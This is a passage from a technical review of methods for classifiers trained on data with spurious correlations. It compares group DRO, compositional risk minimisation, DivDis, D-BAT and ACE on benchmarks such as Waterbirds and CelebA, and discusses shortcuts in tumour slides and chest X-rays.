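Group DRO may also help mainly by weighting existing features better in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this for data that include counterexamples. After the researchers refitted the last layer of both kinds of network, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%, with similar results on their other datasets. The same could be true without counterexamples, but then nothing in the training data would lead group DRO to favour the weights that suit the intended feature.

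The choice of settings may matter too. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) removed one group at a time from both the training and the validation data, and averaged the results over the removed groups. Group DRO then had no advantage on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 42.3% compared with 43.0% for ERM. It kept a large lead on CelebA, with 67.8% against 39.0%, and on MultiNLI, with 34.3% against 7.5%. Some counterexamples usually remained in the training data, so group DRO could still give them more weight. The Waterbirds result is consistent with group DRO benefiting from a validation set that contains every group, but the other two results show that this cannot be the only reason for its advantage.

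### Recovering one missing group

Mahajan and colleagues' own method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), learns a single model and uses no target data. It raised worst-group accuracy in the same test to 78.7% on Waterbirds, 81.8% on CelebA and 58.7% on MultiNLI. It relies on an assumption about how the label y and the shortcut a combine to produce a picture x:

p(x | y, a) is proportional to exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a))

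One term depends on the bird and the other on the background, with no term for particular combinations of the two. The log-probability of a picture in one group then follows from the other three groups:

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant

CRM trains a classifier to predict both the bird and the background, without modelling the pictures themselves. The classifier adds a score for the bird to a score for the background, and training it requires group labels. After training, CRM calculates a new offset for every group, including the missing one, and treats all groups as equally likely. The new offsets are essential, since Waterbirds accuracy was only 55.7% without them.

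When waterbirds on land are missing, as in the test by Kim and colleagues, the training data fit both a rule that recognises waterbirds anywhere and one that recognises them only on water. CRM's assumption is enough to choose between these rules without a target label, so a method that learns only one function can still resolve this kind of ambiguity.

However, it cannot resolve a complete correlation. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their method can recover a missing group only if that group is a weighted sum of the observed groups, with weights that add up to one. Each group can be written as four numbers that stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land. Waterbirds on water are (1, 0, 1, 0) and landbirds on land are (0, 1, 0, 1). Every weighted sum of these two has the form (w, 1 − w, w, 1 − w), which never equals (1, 0, 0, 1), the code for waterbirds on land. At least one of the two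 missing groups therefore has to appear in the training data.

### Digits joined to vehicles

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Shah and colleagues' joined images of digits and vehicles, this time with the vehicle as the intended feature. Digits and vehicles are unrelated in the unlabelled target data, so a classifier that uses only the digit gets half of the target images right.

Under a complete correlation, ERM, JTT and group DRO reached at most 50% accuracy, while DivDis exceeded 75%. Lee and colleagues then added counterexamples by shifting the source distribution step by step towards the target distribution. The existing methods gradually caught up, and all the methods ended with similar accuracy. DivDis's advantage was therefore greatest where the source data gave the least evidence about which feature to use. One actively chosen label was enough to pick the better head, and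 32 random labels also worked. Heatmaps distinguished the heads too, highlighting the digit for one and the vehicle for the other.

This task is harder for last-layer retraining than Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on similar images. When digit and vehicle were completely correlated, refitting the last layer identified the vehicle only about as accurately as refitting a network trained on digits alone, which reached 61.4%. The network had apparently learned little about vehicles that a new last layer could use. Refitting worked well when the correlation was 99%. It also worked under a complete correlation when a second, harder pair of digits replaced the vehicle, reaching 99% accuracy.

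DivDis's disagreement penalty acts on the whole network, so it can change the shared features as well as the heads. That may explain why DivDis did better on the vehicles, although the two papers used different networks and measured accuracy differently. The vehicle result supports diversification more strongly than the Waterbirds result, where an ordinary pretrained network already contained the features needed.

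A further test used images that each combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of these four features was enough to predict the label. The table shows the best accuracy that any head achieved on each feature, in per cent, and the upper bound that Lee and colleagues report. Guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | DivDis, two heads | DivDis, four heads | Upper bound |
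|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 66.5 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 62.5 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Object | 51.5 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Four heads did better than two on every feature, but none of the four learned much about the object. If the object had been the intended feature, target labels could not have helped, because there was no good head to choose.

### DivDis on the standard benchmarks

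When the training data do contain counterexamples, methods that use them can do better. Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA and compared its scores with those published for JTT. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for each way the researchers chose the settings.

| Dataset | Settings chosen by | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 86.7 | 85.6 |
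| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 62.5 | 81.0 |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 81.1 | 55.0 |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 40.6 | 55.0 |

With group labels for tuning, DivDis was 26 points behind JTT on CelebA and about eight points above the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues measured for ERM. Without group labels, it was ahead on both datasets. Lee and colleagues also found that DivDis settings with higher accuracy on held-out source data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on the target, so developers could tune it on source data alone. But they showed this on the standard datasets, whose source data contain counterexamples, and source accuracy would be less informative if the correlation were complete.

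Two features of standard CelebA may explain the weak result. First, gender is a poor guide to women's hair colour, so a classifier that uses only gender does not fit the source data well, and there may be no second good explanation for another head to learn. Lee and colleagues say DivDis will not produce diverse heads when only one function can achieve a low training loss. Second, blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that DivDis implicitly needs enough counterexamples in the validation data for its heads to disagree on.

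## How methods that keep several explanations fail

DivDis needs unlabelled target data in which the competing explanations disagree, and later experiments show that how often they disagree also matters. DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method from the same month, each work best at one rate of disagreement and can lose up to 30 percentage points away from it. ACE, a method from 2025, works over a range of rates, but its developers have to supply a lower limit on the rate. DivDis and D-BAT also depend heavily on the pretrained network, because two classifiers can disagree in many ways unrelated to the features people care about.

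### Three measures with similar names

Suppose a target set has 100 pictures of birds, 30 of them on the wrong background. The bird classifier and the background classifier disagree on those 30, so the mix rate is 0.3. Benoit and colleagues instead report the spurious ratio, which is the share of target pictures on which the shortcut gives the true label, here 0.7. With two labels and two explanations, one of them correct, the spurious ratio is always one minus the mix rate.

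The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues describes the labelled source data, from 0 for a complete correlation to 1 for the same distribution as the target. Raising the mix ratio gives the learner labelled counterexamples, whereas raising the mix rate only changes which unlabelled pictures it receives.

### D-BAT: disagreement on every target example

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains its classifiers one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM network. The second has to fit the source labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled data. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that the two networks give to label 1, the second network minimises

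source loss + α × average over target x of A(x)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and

A(x) = −ln[ p₁(x)(1 − p₂(x)) + (1 − p₁(x))p₂(x) ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two networks give different answers if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the expression equals 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

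D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule is accurate on both the source and the target. Since that rule fits the source, the first network's target error cannot exceed its disagreement on the target with the source-fitting rule that disagrees with it most. D-BAT searches for this rule.

The search provably succeeds in a simple case with two binary features, c and s, that both match every source label. The first network uses c, and the unlabelled data contain only examples in which c and s differ. On these examples, the second network must output the opposite of c, which is s. It must also fit the source labels, which s matches, so it follows s everywhere. The proof uses a mix rate of 1.

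D-BAT also worked in experiments with lower mix rates. On digits joined to pictures of clothing, where the digit was random in the unlabelled data, the better of its two networks reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for ERM. On digits joined to vehicles, it reached 73.3%, compared with 50.0%. D-BAT still reached 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures did not come from the target and showed frogs, cats and other objects in place of the vehicles.

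These results required careful tuning of α, which ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Pagliardini and colleagues recommend a small value when the unlabelled data resemble the source, since a strong penalty could make the second network contradict the first even where the first is correct. They also warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. If telling source from target is easier than learning a new feature, the second network can copy the first network's answers on the source and reverse them on the target.

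### ACE: disagreement only where it already exists

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, ACE, that requires less disagreement between heads. Developers choose a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on only that share of the target data, using the examples where they already differ most.

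Two heads can disagree in two ways, since the first can predict 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. For each target example, ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to find how likely each kind of disagreement is. Suppose the heads put the probability that a picture shows a waterbird at 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of "0, then 1" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97, it is only 0.05, so ACE would choose the first picture.

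Let T₀₁ be the k examples most likely to give "0, then 1", and T₁₀ the k most likely to give "1, then 0". Apart from a constant that sets its strength, the target loss is

(1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [ ℓ(f₁(x), 0) + ℓ(f₂(x), 1) ] + (1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [ ℓ(f₁(x), 1) + ℓ(f₂(x), 0) ]

Both heads also learn the source labels. In a batch of 64 target examples, a lower bound of 0.5 selects 16 examples for each kind of disagreement, and a bound of 0.1 selects three. ACE repeats the selection for every batch. The bound usually starts at zero and rises during training. For data where one kind of disagreement is much rarer than the other, a variant ranks both kinds together instead of selecting equal numbers of each.

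### Which mix rate each loss assumes

Daniels and colleagues checked mathematically whether each of the three disagreement losses reaches its minimum for the true pair of classifiers, such as one that follows the bird and one that follows the background. They call a loss that does "proper".

If two concepts are balanced, each giving label 1 to half of the target, and the mix rate is r, then each of the two kinds of disagreement makes up r/2 of the target and each of the two kinds of agreement makes up (1 − r)/2.

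- DivDis penalises mutual information, which is zero only if the two answers are independent. Independence requires each of the four combinations to make up a quarter of the target, so r/2 = 1/4 and r = 0.5.
- The D-BAT penalty is zero only if the classifiers disagree with certainty on every example, so r = 1.
- The ACE loss is zero for the true pair if each kind of disagreement has at least k examples. If it has fewer, ACE must select an example on which the true pair does not disagree in that way, and the loss is then above zero.

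The table shows each loss for the true pair. The DivDis column assumes definite answers. The other columns assume that each classifier gives its answer a probability of 99%, which makes the lowest possible values 0.02 for D-BAT and 0.04 for ACE.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
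| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a mix rate of 0.1, two heads have to disagree on half of the target images to bring the DivDis penalty to zero, but the bird and background labels differ on only a tenth of them. The remaining disagreements would have to be on images such as ducks on water, where a correct bird classifier and a correct background classifier give the same answer. A flexible network can produce these disagreements without making any errors on the source data.

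The figure of 0.5 applies only to balanced concepts. If the two concepts give label 1 to shares p and q of the target, they are independent at a mix rate of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Daniels and colleagues built target sets from CelebA in which hair colour and gender conflict in every picture. Blond men are so rare that about 98% of these pictures show dark-haired women. The two concepts would therefore be independent at a mix rate of 0.96, so the DivDis penalty is close to its minimum at their actual mix rate of 1.

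A proper loss, meaning one that the true pair of classifiers minimises, may still fail to single out that pair. Under a complete correlation, ERM is proper because the true pair fits the source data perfectly, but two copies of the background classifier fit it equally well. ACE with a lower bound of zero on the mix rate is the same as ERM. A bound far below the true mix rate is valid but does little to separate the heads, and a bound above it rewards false disagreements.

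### Changing the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues had already compared the different losses on the quadrant problem. They fixed the first classifier at the shortcut, the x₂ rule, and trained a second linear classifier with each penalty. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so they used a version that trains them in sequence.

At a mix rate of 1, every unlabelled point lies in one of the two disputed quadrants, and D-BAT finds the correct x₁ rule. DivDis requires the second classifier to agree with the first on half of the points, so the second classifier learns the diagonal rule and gets half of the disputed points wrong. At a mix rate of 0.75, a quarter of the points lie in the source quadrants, where the two classifiers already agree. To reach one half, they have to agree on another quarter of all points, so the second classifier gets a third of the disputed points wrong. At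 0.5, they don't have to agree on any disputed points, and DivDis finds the x₁ rule.

D-BAT fails at a mix rate of 0.5 because it also penalises agreement in the source quadrants. In the proof, the second classifier becomes the exact reverse of the shortcut, so it classifies every disputed point correctly and every source point incorrectly. In the experiments, the boundary turned towards that solution as the mix rate fell. Small neural networks behaved much like linear classifiers.

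This explains a disagreement between the two methods' inventors, who each tested their own method at the mix rate that suits it. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information the wrong measure of diversity because it selects the diagonal in a version of the quadrant problem with target points only in the disputed quadrants. Lee and colleagues' target covers all four quadrants, which gives a mix rate of 0.5, and mutual information selects the correct rule at that rate.

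On images of digits joined to vehicles, both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from their best mix rate. Changing the penalty strength or adding classifiers did not make up for the loss. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA in which hair colour and gender were completely correlated. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
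|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Each method does best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but results at mix rates of 0.5 and 1 differ by less than two points. Having some disagreement in the unlabelled data mattered far more than having the ideal amount. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabelled pictures contain the same correlation as the source, so they cannot help separate the explanations. Invariant learning has a similar limit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves that when the shortcut's relation to the label does not vary detectably between environments, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features.

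### ACE across mix rates and on ordinary Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on six datasets with complete correlations. Three were simple (a version of the quadrant problem, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles), and the others were Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They merged two of MultiNLI's three labels so that the presence of a negation word could completely determine the label. They scored each pair of heads on both the intended feature and the shortcut, using test labels to match heads to features.

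Averaged over the six datasets, the results followed the theory. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat all the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose, so a single cautious bound does not suit every target.

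They also ran the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, whose training set includes some counterexamples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation of the worst-group score in brackets. Background accuracy measures how well a head recognises land and water.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 51.1 (10.2) | 63.1 |
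| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 (23.4) | 68.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 (12.8) | 74.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 (8.1) | 72.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 (2.3) | 90.7 |

ACE beat DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, but this gap is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as a separate concept. Both methods' worst-group scores are far below the roughly 90% that group DRO reached with group labels. That comparison with group DRO uses results from different papers, with different amounts of tuning, but it fits the earlier finding that methods designed to use counterexamples do better when the data contain some.

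D-BAT scores low because its second network is trained to disagree with the first, so the first needs to rely on one feature. The counterexamples prevent a network from fitting the training data with the background alone, so the first network may learn a mixture of features. When Daniels and colleagues trained one network on the background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

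Developers rarely know the mix rate of unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many bounds and watching its loss on held-out source and target data. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise. The method gave a strong signal on the constructed images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they call their cut-off for a significant rise ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test results.

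Source data are a poor substitute for this check. Lee and colleagues proposed tuning DivDis by its accuracy on source data, but Daniels and colleagues found that when the correlation was complete, DivDis's loss on source data was roughly unrelated to its errors on the target.

### Changing the pretrained network

Even with suitable unlabelled data, the result depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. They used Waterbirds without counterexamples, and Office-Home, where a network trains on clip art and product pictures of 65 kinds of object and then classifies ordinary photographs. They reported results for the better DivDis head, assuming that someone always picks it, and for the second D-BAT network.

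The table shows five of the combinations, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home, in per cent. "Supervised" networks learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining on the same photographs without labels.

| Network | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
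|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |

Moving from the best network to the second best lowered performance by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. The best network for Waterbirds was not the best for Office-Home, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would work. With the supervised transformer, DivDis did worse than ERM on both datasets. On Office-Home, which has no known complete correlation, the choice of network affected performance far more than diversification did.

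The best network for D-BAT can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from small photographs in which two shortcuts matched every training label. A simple fully connected network tends to learn one shortcut, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other. D-BAT needs unlabelled data that contradict the shortcut its first network has learned. When the unlabelled data always contradicted the simple network's shortcut and the ResNet's was right half the time, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they swapped the roles of the two shortcuts and kept the labelled training data the same, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%.

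### Why more classifiers do not solve the problem

Adding more classifiers may not make these methods more likely to find the right explanation. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five with the second-best networks and found no meaningful improvement over two. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT network stayed at 57.1%, and the ones added later scored about 45%. DivDis got worse when they increased its heads to 64, perhaps because averaging the penalty over so many pairs made it hard to optimise.

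These tests had one known shortcut or none. Extra classifiers may still help when the data contain several simple features, as in Lee and colleagues' images with four features.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For N target examples, there can be 2N − 1 classifiers of which any two agree on at most half of the examples, although none of them is right more than half the time. Suppose there are four target pictures, all with true label 0. Seven classifiers could give them these labels:

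0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001

Any two of these rows match in at most two places, and none contains more than two zeros. All seven classifiers could also fit the source perfectly, because the source labels do not determine the answers on these four pictures. A few target labels would then help choose among seven classifiers that are no better than guessing.

Networks choose labels less arbitrarily than this. Benoit and colleagues measured how often two networks trained on the same labelling agree on new pictures. On a task built from small photographs, agreement was 83% for the true labelling, 63% for one with random target labels, 82% for the labellings D-BAT found and 81% for those DivDis found. But the D-BAT and DivDis labellings matched the true one on only 60% and 57% of test pictures, respectively. The methods had found regular patterns that networks learn easily, but not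 the distinction people intended.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for ACE, whose heads may learn to disagree using unrelated features as long as the heads fit the source data. ACE assumes that few examples lie between the concepts people use, so that confident disagreement pushes the decision boundaries into those gaps. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising the distance between source and target representations. This would discourage disagreements based on the domain itself, but it could also introduce the failures of domain-invariant training.

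Methods that keep several explanations therefore need prior assumptions as well. DivDis and D-BAT build a mix rate into their losses, and ACE requires developers to supply a bound on that rate. All three also depend on the network separating birds from backgrounds more readily than it makes countless other distinctions. Domain experts can sometimes estimate how often bird and background conflict in the target data, but they have little basis for predicting which pretrained network will separate them.

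### Averaging instead of choosing

Some methods keep several explanations without choosing between them. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT networks on five classes of object, averaged their predictions, and tested this ensemble on other classes. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident about these unfamiliar pictures, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 70%. On the familiar classes, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble.

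*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of keeping several explanations to networks that continue adjusting to unlabelled pictures while in use. Such networks usually learn to make their own predictions more confident. Five runs of one existing method on blurred photographs, differing only in random seed, ended with almost the same confidence score but accuracies from 32.9% to 45.1%. Confidence on the target data therefore did not single out a good predictor, and neither does accuracy on the source data.

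The method adapts several copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. It uses penalties to keep the copies different and averages their predictions. It improved on existing methods by 1 to 4 points. When pictures arrived one at a time, the gain was 2 to 3 points, but with one network, simply keeping several copies gained 2.2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging out the instability between runs.

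Averaging an ensemble cannot resolve a real conflict between two classifiers, as in the quadrant problem, and it cannot recover a feature that no member has learned.

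## Hospital images: tumour slides and chest drains

Researchers made most of the ambiguous datasets described so far by joining pictures together or deleting counterexamples. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on two sets of hospital images whose ambiguity arose naturally. On tumour slides from an unseen hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for domain-adversarial training (DANN). But much of the difficulty with the slides comes from differences in stain colour, which simpler methods also correct. On chest X-rays, where a model can detect the treatment instead of the disease, DivDis gained little.

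### Tumour slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals, used to find breast cancer that has spread. The WILDS benchmark cuts the slides into patches 96 pixels wide, and the task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Pathologists marked the tumours on ten slides per hospital, which gives 455,954 labelled patches. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, the fourth is used for validation and the fifth for testing.

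Labelling slides is slow work for experts, but hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides in the course of normal operation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, therefore added patches from 90 unlabelled slides per hospital, including 600,030 patches from each of the fourth and fifth hospitals. They then compared several ways of using them:

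- CORAL again matches the variances and correlations of the source and target features, and here their means too.
- Noisy Student trains a "teacher" network on the labelled patches, uses its predictions to label the others, and trains a "student" on both sets with distorted images. The student then becomes the next teacher.
- Pseudo-labelling also trains a network on its own predictions, but renews them at every training step. FixMatch does the same and requires the predictions to hold when the image is distorted.
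- SwAV first learns features from the unlabelled patches by grouping similar images, and then trains on the source labels.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. Augmentation here means randomly distorting the training images, including their colours. Every method below the first row used it, except possibly DivDis, whose score comes from Lee and colleagues.

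| Method | Training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 85.8 (1.9) | 70.8 (7.2) |
| ERM | 90.6 (1.2) | 82.0 (7.4) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 91.3 (1.3) | 67.7 (8.2) |
| DANN | 86.9 (2.2) | 68.4 (9.2) |
| FixMatch | 91.3 (1.1) | 71.0 (4.9) |
| CORAL | 90.4 (0.9) | 77.9 (6.6) |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 (0.5) | 86.7 (1.7) |
| DivDis | – | 90.4 (1.8) |
| SwAV | 92.3 (0.4) | 91.4 (2.0) |

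Lee and colleagues' comparison leaves out ERM and SwAV. ERM with augmentation did better than DANN and CORAL without using any unlabelled patches. SwAV, which trains only one predictor, scored one point higher than DivDis, though that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues also report 82.5% for a different diversification method by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, about the same as ERM. Looking for several explanations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy at this hospital.

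The methods also had different information. DivDis trained on unlabelled patches from the fourth hospital, while the others used patches from the fifth, the test hospital. That made the task harder for DivDis, but its default procedure uses 16 labels to choose between its two heads.

If each method had ten runs, as WILDS specifies for this dataset, the variation between runs would give ERM's average a standard error of about 2.3 points. CORAL's deficit of four points could then be chance, but DANN's deficit of almost 14 points would be hard to explain that way.

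### Why alignment did not help

Class proportions may explain part of DANN's poor result. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues expect about 95% of the unlabelled ones to be normal. By the counting argument for label shift, if DANN aligned the features of the two sets exactly and made no errors on the labelled patches, it would classify half of the unlabelled patches as tumour and so misclassify at least 47% of the normal ones. If it misclassified the same share of normal patches in the test set, where half of the patches contain tumour, its accuracy could not exceed about 76%. DANN's actual accuracy of 68.4% is consistent with this limit, but real alignment is only partial, so the calculation doesn't prove that class proportions were the cause.

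Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight WILDS datasets, and neither DANN nor CORAL beat ERM on any of the six where they were tested. The only clear successes for any method were on Camelyon17 and on satellite images of land use, where Noisy Student and SwAV improved on ERM. Those two methods rely heavily on data augmentation, which is less developed for text and molecules than for images. Poor implementation probably does not explain the failures, because every method except CORAL beat ERM on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches.

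### Ambiguity or a change of stain?

Camelyon17 shows underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the unseen one. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, found a standard deviation of 6.4 points in accuracy between ten runs that differed only in random seed. Some networks did well at every hospital, but the training and validation data were not enough to identify them reliably, even though the validation data came from a separate hospital.

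The cause seems to be mostly colour. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five hospitals use the same type of scanner while the other two each use a different one. Sagawa and colleagues found that augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, and part of that augmentation randomly changed the slides' colours to imitate differences in staining.

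Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested the role of stain more directly. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. A network trained on three hospitals had an AUC of 0.998 on data like its training data and 0.754 at another hospital. They then applied Macenko normalisation, which estimates the colours of the dyes in each image and redraws the image in the dye colours of one training patch. This raised the AUC at the other hospital to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation between seeds from 0.059 to 0.001. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form lowered the AUC to 0.631. Standardising the colour channels of each image, a simpler method, worked as well as Macenko normalisation.

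The correction used no labels from the new hospital and produced a single network. It added an assumption that pathologists could check, that the exact shade of the dye does not affect the diagnosis. Camelyon17 is therefore underspecified in a different way from Waterbirds without counterexamples, where two identifiable features predict every training label. The Camelyon17 training data do not determine how a network should respond to colours absent from them, and there may be no second feature that predicts tumours.

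Stain could still be a shortcut within the training hospitals. The labelled training patches come from only 30 slides, and Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, notes that if the data were divided by slide, the share of patches containing tumour would range from 0.1% to 83% across the parts. If a few slides supply most of the tumour patches, their colours may help a network predict the label. This is conjecture, but it would also explain why testing on patches from slides seen in training overstates accuracy so much.

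### Pretrained pathology models

Ordinary training from scratch still generalises poorly to new hospitals on these data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the WILDS baseline and got 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals.

Models pretrained on large collections of pathology slides transfer much better. Koyun kept eight pretrained models fixed, fitted a simple classifier to each model's features using patches from one hospital, and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. The mean AUC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, which was trained on general images and their captions, to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was trained on pathology slides. These figures are not comparable with the WILDS accuracies because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patches. A model with a high AUC can still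 make many errors if its threshold for "tumour" does not suit the new hospital.

Pretrained pathology models still contain information that a classifier could use as a shortcut. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that all of them strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from their features than the type of cancer, and classification errors tended to involve confusing an image with others from the same centre. If one hospital supplied most of the tumours in a training set, a classifier built on these features could learn to recognise the hospital.

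### Drains in chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a thin tube to drain air from the chest. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect patients who are already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed an existing network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had one, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, a difference that could not be seen in the overall figure of 0.87. The network was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who are in the most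 danger. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same pattern in CheXpert, another large collection.

Because untreated lung collapses might be smaller and harder to see, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) looked only at small ones. It kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Most models did well when a drain was present, but all were at chance when it was absent. The models outlined the collapsed area poorly in both groups. Since the drain helped them classify the X-ray but not find the collapse, they were probably responding to the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that this shortcut also explains much of a known gap in accuracy between men and women. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced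 the data by whether a drain was present.

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads on CXR14, hoping that one would base its predictions on the chest drain and the other on the lung. The table gives their test results.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all cases | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.898 | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
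| DivDis | 0.934 | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis did modestly better on untreated patients, ranking an untreated patient above someone without a pneumothorax 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for ERM and 72.1% for pseudo-labelling, which, like DivDis, used unlabelled X-rays. The gain is probably real, since it exceeds the variation between runs, but the gap between treated and untreated patients narrowed only from 0.187 to 0.165. Accuracy rose by five points while the overall AUC hardly changed, which suggests that DivDis mainly had a better threshold for calling an X-ray positive.

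DivDis also needed more information than the table shows. Its unlabelled X-rays were sampled to include equal numbers with and without drains, which requires knowing which images show a drain. A developer with that knowledge could use it directly by giving more weight to untreated cases or training with group DRO.

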